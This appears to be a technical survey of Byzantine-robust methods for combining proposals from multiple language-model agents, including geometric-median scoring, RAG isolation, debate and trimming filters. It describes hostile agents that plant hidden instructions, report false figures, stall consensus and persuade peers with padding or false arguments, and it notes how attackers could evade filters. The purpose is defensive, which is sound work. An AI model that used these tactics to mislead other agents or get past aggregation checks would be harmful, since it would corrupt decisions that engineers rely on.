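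Evaluators often score several qualities at once, so each submits a vector. The geometric median extends the median to vectors. It is the point z that minimises the sum of the straight-line distances to the score vectors y₁ to y_N:

z = arg min Σ ‖z − yᵢ‖

With two or more qualities there is no general formula for z, but Weiszfeld's iteration approaches it step by step.

1. Start at the mean.
2. Give each vector a weight of one divided by its distance from the current point.
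3. Move to the weighted mean, and repeat until the point barely moves.

Distant vectors get small weights, so an outlier loses influence at each step. On the five scores above, the procedure moves from 64.2 to 75.4, then to 78.6, and approaches 80. For single numbers, sorting is quicker. If the current point lands on one of the vectors, the distance is zero and the division fails, so practical versions set a minimum distance.

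An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of inputs that an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. An attacker can do this to the mean with one input, but needs at least half of the inputs to do it to the geometric median, which is two judges out of three or five out of ten.

Bad vectors can still move the geometric median when they make up less than half of the total. If a share α of the vectors is bad and the rest lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of that point. The factor multiplying r is 1.03 when one vector in five is bad and 1.34 when two in five are. It grows without limit as α approaches one half.

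### DecentLLMs

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a full system built on this method that has no leader. In earlier designs, one leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it, so a bad leader can waste whole rounds, and a mediocre answer can pass because enough agents find it acceptable.

Worker agents answer the question in parallel without seeing one another's answers. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on how well it avoids each of five faults: contradicting known facts, inventing facts, failing to follow the instructions, departing from the context, and using faulty logic. The evaluators exchange their scores by reliable broadcast, compute the geometric median of each answer's scores, and return the answer with the highest result.

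On 100 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a system that needs a two-thirds quorum and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. They got these two figures by assuming that the leader would propose the answer ranked about a third of the way down the list under the two-thirds quorum, and the middle one under the majority. Neither baseline is a plurality vote, which is the obvious alternative for a panel and would have been easy to count on multiple-choice questions. The result shows that taking the top-ranked answer beats taking one from further down.

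Jo and Park also don't specify how to reduce the five numbers in the median vector to one. The geometric median of five-part vectors is itself a five-part vector, and vectors have no natural order from best to worst, yet they call this vector a "score" and pick the highest. In a worked example, the winning answer has a robust score of 88.2. The median of the nine evaluators' totals for that answer is 84, so the system did not take the median of the totals. It may have added up the five parts of the median vector.

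The method of combining the parts of a median vector can change which proposal wins. Suppose agent 9's proposal has a median vector of 4 for factual contradiction and 20 for each of the other four parts, while agent 1's has 16 throughout. If the parts are added, agent 9 wins 84 to 80 despite the false 14%. If proposals are ranked by their lowest part, agent 1 wins 16 to 4. A team that uses several criteria should set a minimum for factual accuracy and add up the rest only for proposals that meet it.

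Jo and Park then tested how many Byzantine evaluators the system could withstand. They kept eight honest evaluators and added up to seven Byzantine ones, which gave full marks to a Byzantine worker's answer and zero to the others. The system chose a correct answer with six Byzantine evaluators but chose the Byzantine worker's answer with seven. Jo and Park describe seven as beyond the geometric median's limit, although seven of 15 evaluators is still a minority.

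A breakdown point guarantees only that the result stays within some distance of the honest scores. With seven attackers in 15, the factor given above is about 2.1, which is loose enough for two answers to swap places. The geometry probably explains the rest. Each vector pulls on the median with equal force, however far away it is. Seven identical vectors pull in the same direction, while eight honest ones pull in slightly different directions and partly cancel out.

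The ordinary median of the totals would have withstood this attack. Honest evaluators' totals range from 66 to 100 for the answer that won the worked example, and from 0 to 39 for the Byzantine answer. Adding seven zeros to the winner's totals and seven scores of 100 to the Byzantine answer's gives medians of 66 and 39. Another answer ties with the winner at 66, and both are correct. This is only one question, but it suggests that a panel that needs one number per proposal should add up each evaluator's criterion scores and then take the median of the totals.

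### RoPoLL

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies the scoring step by itself. It takes the geometric median of the scores from several language model judges, which are commonly averaged.

The analysis uses the Huber contamination model from robust statistics. Each judge i gives an honest score vector with probability 1 − αᵢ and an arbitrary one with probability αᵢ. Honest scores contain noise but are right on average. The arbitrary ones cover attacks as well as accidents, such as a parser that records zeros when it can't read a judge's output. Let α be the average of the αᵢ, and let ρ be a radius around the true scores within which honest scores usually fall. The main theorem gives

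error ≤ ρ × (1 − α − β)/√(1 − 2α − 2β)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where N is the number of independent judges and β is a safety margin between 0 and 1/2 − α.

The theorem's guarantee is very weak for small panels. With three judges, as in the experiments, the guaranteed probability is below 32% even without corruption, because β must be below 0.5. At a corruption rate of 30%, it is below 6%. Reaching 95% with α and β both at 0.2 would take about 150 independent judges.

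Real judges aren't independent either. If any two have correlation γ, then N judges carry about as much information as

N/(1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent ones. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.5, which makes three judges worth about 1.5, and no number of them worth much more than two. Their version of the theorem for correlated judges guarantees a probability of 1 − 1/(β² × effective number). This is positive only if the effective number exceeds four, so for judges like these it guarantees nothing, although the paper describes it as non-trivial.

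The case for RoPoLL therefore rests on its experiments. Acharya and colleagues grouped 13 open-weight models of 4 to 675 billion parameters into panels of three and replaced some of the scores with corrupt ones. The most realistic attack randomly sets each quality in a corrupt score to the bottom or top of the scale. At a corruption rate of 30% on HelpSteer 2, a benchmark with human ratings from 0 to 4, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. A single 675-billion-parameter judge had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate than the mean.

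The paper's largest gains, of up to 540 times, come from an attack that uses scores far outside the scale. On HelpSteer 2, the mean's error reached about 4,951 and the geometric median's reached 9.2. But even 9.2 is larger than any error that scores between 0 and 4 could produce, so code that rejected out-of-range scores would have done better than either method.

Validation would also remove much of the natural corruption that motivates RoPoLL. The parser could not read the judges' output in 0.6% of cases on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, and the smallest judge's failure rate was 33%. The parser recorded each failure as a score of zero. If it recorded a missing value instead, there would be no false score, and the median would be computed from the remaining judges.

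### Is a majority of evaluators honest?

Both systems assume that fewer than half of the scores are corrupt. If the ten rollback agents also act as evaluators, eight of them start out honest. If three of those eight obeyed agent 10's hidden instruction, five of the ten evaluators would be corrupt, which violates the assumption.

A majority of judges can also be corrupt by chance. If each of three judges independently fails 30% of the time, at least two fail in 22% of cases. With nine judges, a majority fails in 10% of cases. RoPoLL's panels must often have been past their breakdown point in the 30% tests, but the geometric median still did better than the mean overall.

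Honest evaluators can also be wrong in the same direction, which is a harder problem. In Jo and Park's worked example, agent 9's wrong answer had a robust score of 83.0, barely below three correct ones at 83.8 to 88.2, while another correct answer had only 55.6. No attacker caused these scores, but agent 9's proposal is written confidently and gives precise figures, and if all the evaluators favour such prose, its median score will be high too. The theory behind RoPoLL excludes such cases by assuming that honest judges are right on average.

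For these reasons, scores should have a limited role. The rollback panel can use them to choose among proposals that support the winning verdict. The evaluators should see the error log when they assess factual accuracy.

### Writing a new text from several proposals

Selecting one proposal discards whatever is useful in the others. Fine-Grained Self-Consistency, a method from Wang, Li and colleagues, instead gives all the responses to a language model and asks it to extract what they have in common and write a new response from that. Before doing this, it can drop the responses with the lowest average similarity to the rest, and it can shorten the prompt by clustering near-duplicates and keeping one from each cluster.

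Merging five responses per problem did better than selecting one of them. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 74.5% of problems with the merged program, 70.5% with Universal Self-Consistency and 69.8% with a random pick. GPT-4 solved 87.1%, 86.1% and 82.5%, respectively. When GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of news articles, it gave the merged summary the top score in 54% of cases and the summary chosen by Universal Self-Consistency the top score in 26.5%.

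One of the researchers' own examples, a news story about a tennis player's wedding, shows the danger. The model was instructed to extract the consensus of five summaries, but its merged summary calls the player a two-time Grand Slam champion, a detail that appears in only one of them. That detail was harmless, but a false one could have got in the same way.

A model that merges the six proposals for rolling back might write: "Roll back: errors rose from 0.2% to as much as 14%, and failures are at least seven times higher." Five of the agents reported 1.4% and only agent 9 reported 14%, but the merged sentence reads as the joint view of all six, without showing who reported which figure. Picking agent 9's proposal would spread the same falsehood, but the engineers would know which agent it came from.

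A safer way to merge is to break each rationale into separate claims and record which agents made each one. Code then admits a claim only if at least three agents made it (f + 1, so at least one is honest) or if it matches the evidence. In the example, 1.4% passes both tests and 14% passes neither. An honest agent can still be mistaken, so counting agents is a weaker test than checking the log. Counting also drops a true claim that only one agent noticed, unless someone checks it against the evidence.

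### Isolating proposals before merging them

The strongest guarantees for combined free text come from work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search returns. An attacker may have planted some of these documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents RobustRAG, which splits the documents into separate groups and has a model answer from each group alone before combining the results. A planted document can therefore corrupt only its own group's answer.

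RobustRAG can then combine the answers in two ways. One extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in many answers, and prompts the model again with only these. The other builds the final text one token at a time by combining the model's next-token predictions from each group. Both limit how much a few corrupt answers can affect the output, which makes it possible to prove a worst-case bound.

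On the rollback panel, a trusted model could read each proposal in a separate session and list its keywords. Keeping only the keywords that appear in at least three proposals would retain "1.4%", provided enough agents state it, and drop "14%". Agent 10's instruction never reaches the model that writes the final text, although it may corrupt the keywords listed for Agent 10's own proposal.

However, keywords don't record how things are related. If "release", "outage", "errors" and "caused" were all kept, the final model would have to guess whether the release or the outage was to blame. Honest agents can also split the count by using different words for the same thing, since "failures" isn't counted towards "errors". Combining predictions token by token should preserve more of the grammar, but it needs the model's probabilities, which many hosted models don't fully provide.

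*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another. It draws a graph with a node for each document and a line between any two that conflict, then takes the largest independent set, which is the largest group of nodes with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the documents that the search ranked as more reliable. In an example with five documents, two of them corrupt, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie, and the method uses the ranking to choose the first. Finding the largest set is practical for up to about 20 documents. For larger collections, the method works on samples, and its guarantee then holds with high probability.

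This method works surprisingly well in the rollback case. Agents 1 to 5 agree on the verdict and the error rate, and agents 6 to 8 and agent 10 form a second consistent set. Agent 9 contradicts the first set on the error rate and the second on the verdict, so it belongs to neither. Choosing the largest set, agents 1 to 5, excludes both attackers without anyone opening the error log. The result depends on a contradiction detector that distinguishes 1.4% from 14%, which code can do if the figures are in slots.

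The method can't catch a false claim that no other agent addresses. If agent 9 reported the correct rate and added that customers had lost data, it would contradict no one on its own side and would join the largest set. If both attackers backed "keep" without contradicting agents 6 to 8, the sets would tie at five each, and the tie-break would decide the outcome. Search results come with a ranking that can break ties, but a panel of agents doesn't. A team could rank agents by past accuracy, although an attacker could build a good record before attacking.

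The idea of isolation transfers to agents more easily than its guarantees do. The guarantees hold only if every agent writes its proposal before reading anyone else's. Otherwise, the count of corrupt sources would be wrong. The agents also share their evidence, so a false entry planted in the error log would reach all ten, and separating their proposals afterwards would not help.

### Selection or synthesis for the rollback panel

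Writing a new text would add little for the rollback panel. Its question has three possible verdicts, the important facts are in slots, and a rationale has at most 60 words. Code can report the verdict and the count, remove agent 9's proposal because its figure fails the check against E1, and attach one of the five remaining rationales word for word with its author's name. Evaluators can choose the rationale, since a poor choice among five checked texts would do little harm.

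The engineers should also see the best argument for keeping the release, which is that the spike came from one region. A consensus text would leave this argument out because most of the panel did not make it, yet it is the claim most worth checking before a rollback.

Synthesis makes more sense for a task such as an incident report, where the timeline, the affected customers and the cause may each come from a different agent. A model can write the connecting prose from a list of claims that have passed the checks, and code can verify that every number in the finished text appears on that list.

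## What happens when agents read each other and revise

Every method so far combines proposals that the agents wrote separately. A panel can also let its agents read one another's proposals and change their minds before the final count. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although the agents may do no more than read and answer again. It works in rounds:

1. Each agent submits a first proposal without seeing any other, and code stores it.
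2. Code sends every agent the other proposals, together with its own.
3. Each agent submits a revised proposal, which may be the same as before.
4. The panel repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds or until the verdicts stop changing.

Revision lets agents pool evidence, which counting their verdicts can't do. In the rollback case, agent 6 cites the breakdown by region (E2), while agent 2 cites only the error log (E1). If agent 2 reads that the spike came from one region and then looks at E2, it may change its verdict for a good reason. A vote without revision would count the verdict agent 2 reached on partial evidence. Agents can also catch one another's mistakes, such as a misread decimal point.

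Agents' recommendations are no longer independent once they have read each other and revised. Six agents that agree on rolling back after a discussion may be repeating one agent's reading of the evidence, whereas six that recommend it separately have each read the evidence themselves.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz and colleagues used the number game from the first section to test whether agents can converge when they have no reason to prefer one number to another. Groups had 4, 8 or 16 agents. In each round, every agent received a summary of the previous round, sent its new number and justification to all the others, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended once two-thirds of the agents voted to stop.

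Only 41.6% of the 600 games without attackers ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16, and Qwen3-14B groups also did worse when their prompt mentioned possible attackers. These results are poor for a task that a short program could solve in one round, for instance by having every agent adopt the lowest number it has seen.

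With even one Byzantine agent among eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, the share of games with valid consensus collapsed, mainly because of the timeouts mentioned earlier. The attackers caused this even though the game didn't let them send different messages to different agents. The results appear in a chart without exact rates.

The voting rule probably made stalling easier. Ending the game took a two-thirds vote, which is eight votes in a group of eight honest agents and four attackers, so the game could end only if every honest agent voted to stop or at least one attacker did. The attackers' prompt included the advice that voting to continue was usually best.

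It's hard to say how these rates would carry over to advice. Agreeing on a number is simpler, because code can check whether two numbers match. But advisers have evidence that may lead them to the same verdict, whereas agents in the number game have no reason to prefer 17 to 32.

Agents that exchange prose seem to converge. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had agents send one another written opinions and scored each message by its sentiment. The agents typically reached consensus, and their disagreement shrank exponentially. However, their consensus differed from the prediction of the standard DeGroot model, in which each participant repeatedly averages its neighbours' opinions and the group ends at a weighted average of its starting positions. A panel may therefore converge on a position that its first proposals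 would not have predicted.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the number game with frontier models. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* used a variant with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and its agents also often failed without help from code. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), which used a different game on networks. With 36 agents running on open models, 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%) reached consensus, compared with 18% to 95% in similar experiments with people. Games that had not reached consensus by round 30 tended not to reach it later. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed in one of the hardest settings, a network of tight clusters whose agents could not send messages.

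### Changes of mind that need no peers

An agent that changes its answer after a discussion may have responded to a reason, to the number of agents against it, or simply to being asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 of the questions where they disagreed, each agent reconsidered its first answer under each of three conditions: alone, after seeing only the other agents' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

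The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw the others' answers and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. So most of the changes during a debate would have happened even if the agents hadn't seen each other's responses. The share of answers changed when reconsidering alone ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

Of the answers that survived solitary reconsideration, 29% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw what the others had chosen. Those 960 switches included 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. The gain for the group was very small:

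| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Compared with having each agent reconsider alone, the full exchange corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. Hao and colleagues tested only one round among copies of one model, which can add little to one another's answers. Still, any claim that debate improves a panel needs a comparison with reconsidering alone, and many evaluations leave it out.

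### Better reasons or a bigger crowd

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, reported far larger gains. They used a logic puzzle in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. The agents, usually three, first assigned a role to every character. They then discussed the characters one at a time, and after each discussion every agent could revise its answer for that character. A vote on each character gave the final solution.

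The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight. Part of this gain may come from the extra thinking, which the experiments didn't control for by having agents work through the characters again alone. The starting vote was also unusually weak. With four characters, it solved 17% of puzzles, while the average agent solved 35% alone, presumably because two weaker agents often outvoted a strong one. If so, discussion could produce a large gain over the vote just by having the weaker agents copy the strong one.

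In the same experiments, agents rarely abandoned a wrong majority. Agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Among those that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 30% and, in one team, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in under 4%. These corrections improved the group's final accuracy more than any other kind of change.

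Wu and colleagues also found signs that reasons matter. Agents were right over 90% of the time when they followed arguments that another model had rated as sound. When they didn't, all but one model were right less than 55% of the time. This evidence is partly circular, because a sound argument in a logic puzzle usually leads to the right answer.

Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. An agent that simply followed the larger side would produce much the same pattern.

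Following a majority is useful when the majority is right. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a single switch to the majority answer could turn a group's loss into a gain if that answer was better, or a gain into a loss if it was worse. Pressure from the five honest agents that favour rolling back would help the panel if the release caused the errors, but if a regional outage caused them, the same pressure would tend to silence the three agents that had noticed it.

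### What makes a message persuasive

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied when an agent's answer changes. They ran debates among three copies of the same open model, repeating this with three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. For cases in which an agent changed its answer, they stopped the agent just after it had read its peers' responses and forced it to answer before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer matched the agent's eventual new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% when agents changed their answers without peers. The other two models' early answers also matched more often with peers than without, at 52% against 35% and 49% against 13%.

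Agents often choose the new answer first and write the argument for it afterwards, so a revised rationale is a poor record of why an agent switched.

The peer's own reasoning still has a large effect. For Qwen3.5-9B, a message with the reasoning but not the final answer moved the reader's preference about twice as far as one with only the answer. The description of the peer also had an effect, and its track record mattered more than its professional status. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description. A panel should therefore remove anything that agents say about their own reliability, since a Byzantine agent can claim a perfect record.

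That reasoning persuades does not mean that good reasoning persuades. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had models argue for a wrong answer to readers that had initially answered correctly. Showing the persuader's visible thinking, the working that some models write before they answer, raised its success by 21 percentage points on average. The researchers then replaced that thinking with other text:

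| Text shown with the argument | Readers persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding worked almost as well as reasoning, and repetition worked better. The last row suggests that readers do respond to content when it conflicts with the argument. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one was always option D. This affected the exact rates, but the differences between models persisted when the researchers swapped the two.

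Hao and colleagues found that filler, meaning generic text that does nothing to solve the problem, can make a wrong answer more or less persuasive depending on the model reading it. They chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead and had a single peer give a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 65% of the time when the peer merely asserted it, 78% when the peer added filler, and 87% when the peer gave a specific, plausible false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 24%, 12% and 37%. The false argument was more persuasive than filler for all three models they tested.

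These results support the 60-word limit on each rationale in the rollback schema, because it leaves little room for padding or repetition. The limit does not stop agent 9, whose false 14% fits in one short sentence. The risk of agents being misled may also be greater for advice than for factual questions, because Zhao and colleagues found that models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion.

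Turning on a model's thinking mode lowered the rate at which it accepted wrong answers by 3 to 10 percentage points. Prompting the model to check the argument's logic and evidence also helped, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this can suppress useful changes of mind. When Hao and colleagues urged the agents most likely to follow their peers to be more independent, those agents made fewer harmful switches but also fewer helpful ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

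### Unanimous and wrong

Batra and colleagues also found that after three rounds of debate, the majority's accuracy was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points higher than in the first vote, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when agents reconsidered alone. When a 2 to 1 split became unanimous, the agents agreed on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

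They measured the loss of independence with the formula given earlier for correlated judges. On questions that had divided the agents at first, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after as many rounds of reconsidering alone. At the same correlations, a panel of ten would be equivalent to at most 1.1 independent voters after debate and between 2.3 and 3.4 without it. If f is 2, a quorum of five would still guarantee three honest votes, but those three might be equivalent to little more than one independent vote.

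### Mixing models when a peer may be hostile

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a natural remedy is to include a different model. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested how much this helps when the new agent is honest and how much it hurts when the new agent is an attacker. They started with three agents running the same model and replaced one with an agent running a different model. The attacker had instructions to commit to a plausible wrong answer and argue for it briefly.

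Each cell below covers the honest agents that ran on the original model. It gives their accuracy at the end of the debate, followed by the share of their first-revision changes that ended in a wrong answer.

| Original model and task | No outsider | Honest outsider | Hostile outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 42%, 89% | 71%, 35% | 22%, 90% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 75%, 74% | 81%, 59% | 75%, 76% |
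| Llama 1B, school maths | 40%, 84% | 44%, 75% | 33%, 87% |

An honest outsider helped in all three settings. The Llama-3.1-70B agents were 49 percentage points less accurate with a hostile outsider than with an honest one. That difference includes both the loss of the honest outsider's help and the harm done by the hostile one.

Whether a team should add an outsider that it can't fully trust depends on the chance q that the outsider is hostile. Adding it pays off on average if

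q < gain/(gain + loss)

Nilayam and colleagues apply this to the share of harmful changes and get limits of 98%, 88% and 77% for the three rows, which would make almost any outsider worth adding. But an attacker barely changes that share, because nearly all the changes were harmful without one. Using final accuracy in the same formula gives limits of 59% for Llama-3.1-70B, 96% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for the small model. A team with weak agents therefore has much less reason to trust an outsider than the published limits suggest.

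The researchers then tested whether an outsider can protect a panel that already contains an attacker. They counted how often, on problems that all honest agents had first answered correctly, at least one of those agents ended up wrong. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 14% in a clean panel and 31% with a hostile Llama agent. It fell to 6% when gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two remaining honest agents. With GPT-4.1, the same replacement lowered the rate from 9.1% to 5.4% on hard maths problems and from 7.3% to 2.6% on science problems.

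Diversity probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The outsider, gpt-oss-120b, is probably much better at hard maths than Llama-3.1-70B, so the Llama agents may have gained because their peer was stronger, not because it was a different model. In the test with an attacker already present, the outsider also counted as one of the honest agents, so some of the improvement comes from measuring a different pair of agents. A fair test would add a different model of equal ability. The attacks were also simple, with only one attacker and answers that a peer could check.

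### When to revise

Revision has helped most when agents differed in ability and could check one another's arguments, as in the logic puzzles and the mixed panels on maths. Among copies of one model, most of the benefit came from thinking again, which each agent can do alone. But letting agents read each other also lets every attacker address every honest agent, and it removes much of the independence that made ten agents worth consulting.

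A sensible rule is to revise only when the first verdicts are divided, some agents have evidence or skills that others lack, and something outside the panel can check the claims they exchange. The first condition alone rules out revision for most ordinary questions. Hao's five agents disagreed on only 21% of their questions. If the verdicts are divided but the other conditions don't hold, the team can ask each agent to reconsider alone and then count the verdicts again.

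The rollback panel meets all three conditions, since the agents are split, some of them cite only E1, and the engineers have both logs. But code can pool this evidence without a debate. It can send E2 to the agents that did not cite it and ask them to answer again, without showing them who supports what. This gives agents 1 to 5 the fact most likely to change their answers and keeps agent 10's proposal away from them. If the agents need to read one another's arguments, one round is a reasonable limit unless the team has evidence that more rounds help. In the logic puzzles, a second pass made no significant difference. Protocols that restrict how much peers can change an agent's answer reduce the risk further, and a stopping rule prevents the stalls that Berdoz and colleagues saw.

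### Keeping the first proposals

Code should lock the first verdicts and store the rest of each first proposal unchanged, including the rationale and the evidence cited. Without this record, nobody can tell whether a final count of 9 to 1 began as 9 to 1 or as 5 to 5. The team can also fall back on the first vote if later rounds stall or look corrupted.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 switch to "keep" after reading the other proposals. The team can compare each agent's old and new fields. If both agents now cite E2 and have narrowed the scope from "all regions" to "one region", the team has a specific claim to check. If only the verdict changed, pressure or a hidden instruction is a more likely explanation. A new citation doesn't prove that the agent had a good reason to switch, because the agent may have added it after settling on the answer.

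The team can also use the stored proposals to run the control that Hao and colleagues used. It gives agents 1 and 2 their own first proposals and asks them to reconsider several times without any peers. If they switch about as often as they did in the debate, the other agents probably had little to do with the switches in the debate.

An agent that gives in may also stop mentioning a correct objection. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the activations of four models and found that agents still represented the premise behind their original answer after yielding to a unanimous majority. A team that uses hosted models usually can't inspect activations, but it can read the agent's first proposal, which still contains the objection.

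## Limiting how far one agent can move the others

If a team stores each agent's first proposal, it can see afterwards who changed sides. A protocol can also limit these changes as they happen, so that a few bad messages can't move an honest agent very far. Engineers have been able to do this for numbers since the 1980s, and several research groups have tried to adapt or replace their method for language models.

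### Trimming the extremes

Suppose the rollback agents also estimate how many thousand customers the errors affected. The honest estimates are 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 17, with a mean of 13. Agents 9 and 10 send 90 and 100, which raises the mean of all ten to 29.4. The classical filter limits the damage in three steps:

1. Sort the ten values.
2. Discard the f lowest and the f highest, which here means 10, 11, 90 and 100.
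3. Average the other six. The result is 13.8.

The attackers would have got the same 13.8 by sending 17 each, so exaggerating gains them nothing. Every value that survives the filter lies between two honest values or equals one of them. If a Byzantine value survives, the filter has discarded two values at least as high. Only one of those can come from the other Byzantine agent, so at least one is honest. By the same reasoning, at least one honest value is as low or lower.

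One round isn't enough for the honest agents to agree if the attackers send different numbers to different agents. An agent that receives 90 and 100 moves to 13.8, while one that receives two zeros moves to 12. The round still narrows the gap between honest agents from 7 to at most 1.8, and further rounds shrink it more.

This works when every agent hears every other and n ≥ 3f + 1. If agents hear only some of the others, it also matters which ones they hear. For example, suppose one group of five agents holds 10 and another holds 20, and each agent hears its whole group and two members of the other. With f = 2, every agent discards the two outside values as possible lies, so the groups never agree, even if nobody is lying. If each agent heard a third member of the other group, it would keep one outside value.

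The general condition rules out such splits. It applies to any two separate groups drawn from the agents that remain after any f are set aside as suspects. At least one of the two groups must contain an agent that hears from f + 1 or more unsuspected agents outside its own group.

### The filter in front of language models

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* tested whether trimming helps prompted agents. In its variant of the number game, fifteen honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B faced a varying number of attackers. Code trimmed the previous round's numbers before the honest agents read them and chose their next numbers. A trial succeeded if all honest agents ended with the same number, even if none had started with it.

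With 15 honest agents, the n ≥ 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven attackers. The unfiltered agents often failed with far fewer than seven, and did worse as the number of attackers grew. With the filter, they succeeded in nearly all of the 30 trials at each number of attackers. A smaller test varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each figure below comes from only ten trials.

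| Temperature | Two attackers, no filter | Two attackers, filter | Four attackers, no filter | Four attackers, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

More time didn't rescue the unfiltered agents. With six attackers they failed in all 30 trials, ten each at 10, 20 and 30 rounds.

The filter also worked when it trimmed more values than necessary. With six values cut from each end, all 30 trials succeeded, although there were only zero, two or four attackers. In the ten trials without attackers, trimming raised success from 60% to 100%, so part of the benefit probably has nothing to do with attackers. Cutting six values from each end of 15 leaves three, and a small model presumably settles on a number more easily when given three values than when given 15.

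The attack was also easy for the filter to counter, because the attackers didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the two ends of the scale, where trimming removes values by design. According to the paper, attackers who stay inside the honest range could evade it. On a second network, which was densely connected but not complete, the agents already did well without the filter, and adding it helped little.

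### Why prose can't be sorted and trimmed

The filter needs values that can be ordered and averaged, which free-text proposals can't be. "Roll back", "keep" and "need more data" don't run from low to high, and no sentence is the average of one that blames the new code and one that blames a regional outage. The guarantee that the values the filter keeps lie between honest agents' values therefore doesn't apply to free-text proposals.

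Discarding the most unusual proposals instead would have the same problem as distance filters, which tend to remove honest dissenters such as agents 6 to 8 and keep agent 9.

Trimming is still useful for numeric slots, and it may be the best protection available for an estimate that nobody can look up, such as next week's support costs.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Text can be ranked once somebody has given it a score, and the obvious danger is letting senders score themselves. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have each receiver do the scoring. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent works as follows:

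1. Answer the question and score its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. Send the answer to its neighbours, meaning the agents it is connected to.
3. Score each neighbour's answer by solving the problem independently and comparing the results.
4. Among the neighbours that scored below its own answer, discard up to f with the lowest scores.
5. Answer again after reading its own answer and the remaining ones, highest score first. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that one is right.
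6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose agent 2 scores its own proposal 0.7, agent 6's 0.5, agent 10's 0.4 and agent 9's 0.2, the last because the log shows 1.4%. With f = 2, it discards the two lowest-scoring proposals, those of agents 9 and 10, and still reads agent 6's. The filter discards only low-scoring proposals because a high score is no reason for suspicion.

SAC needs n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds. Ten agents running six rounds need 130 calls, compared with 10 for a single vote.

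The main tests used seven agents: four on a strong model, two on a weak one, and one attacker. The table shows accuracy before and after six rounds in which every agent received messages from all the others.

| Task | Strong and weak models | Strong agents | Weak agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% |
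| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% |
| AIME 2025 competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% |
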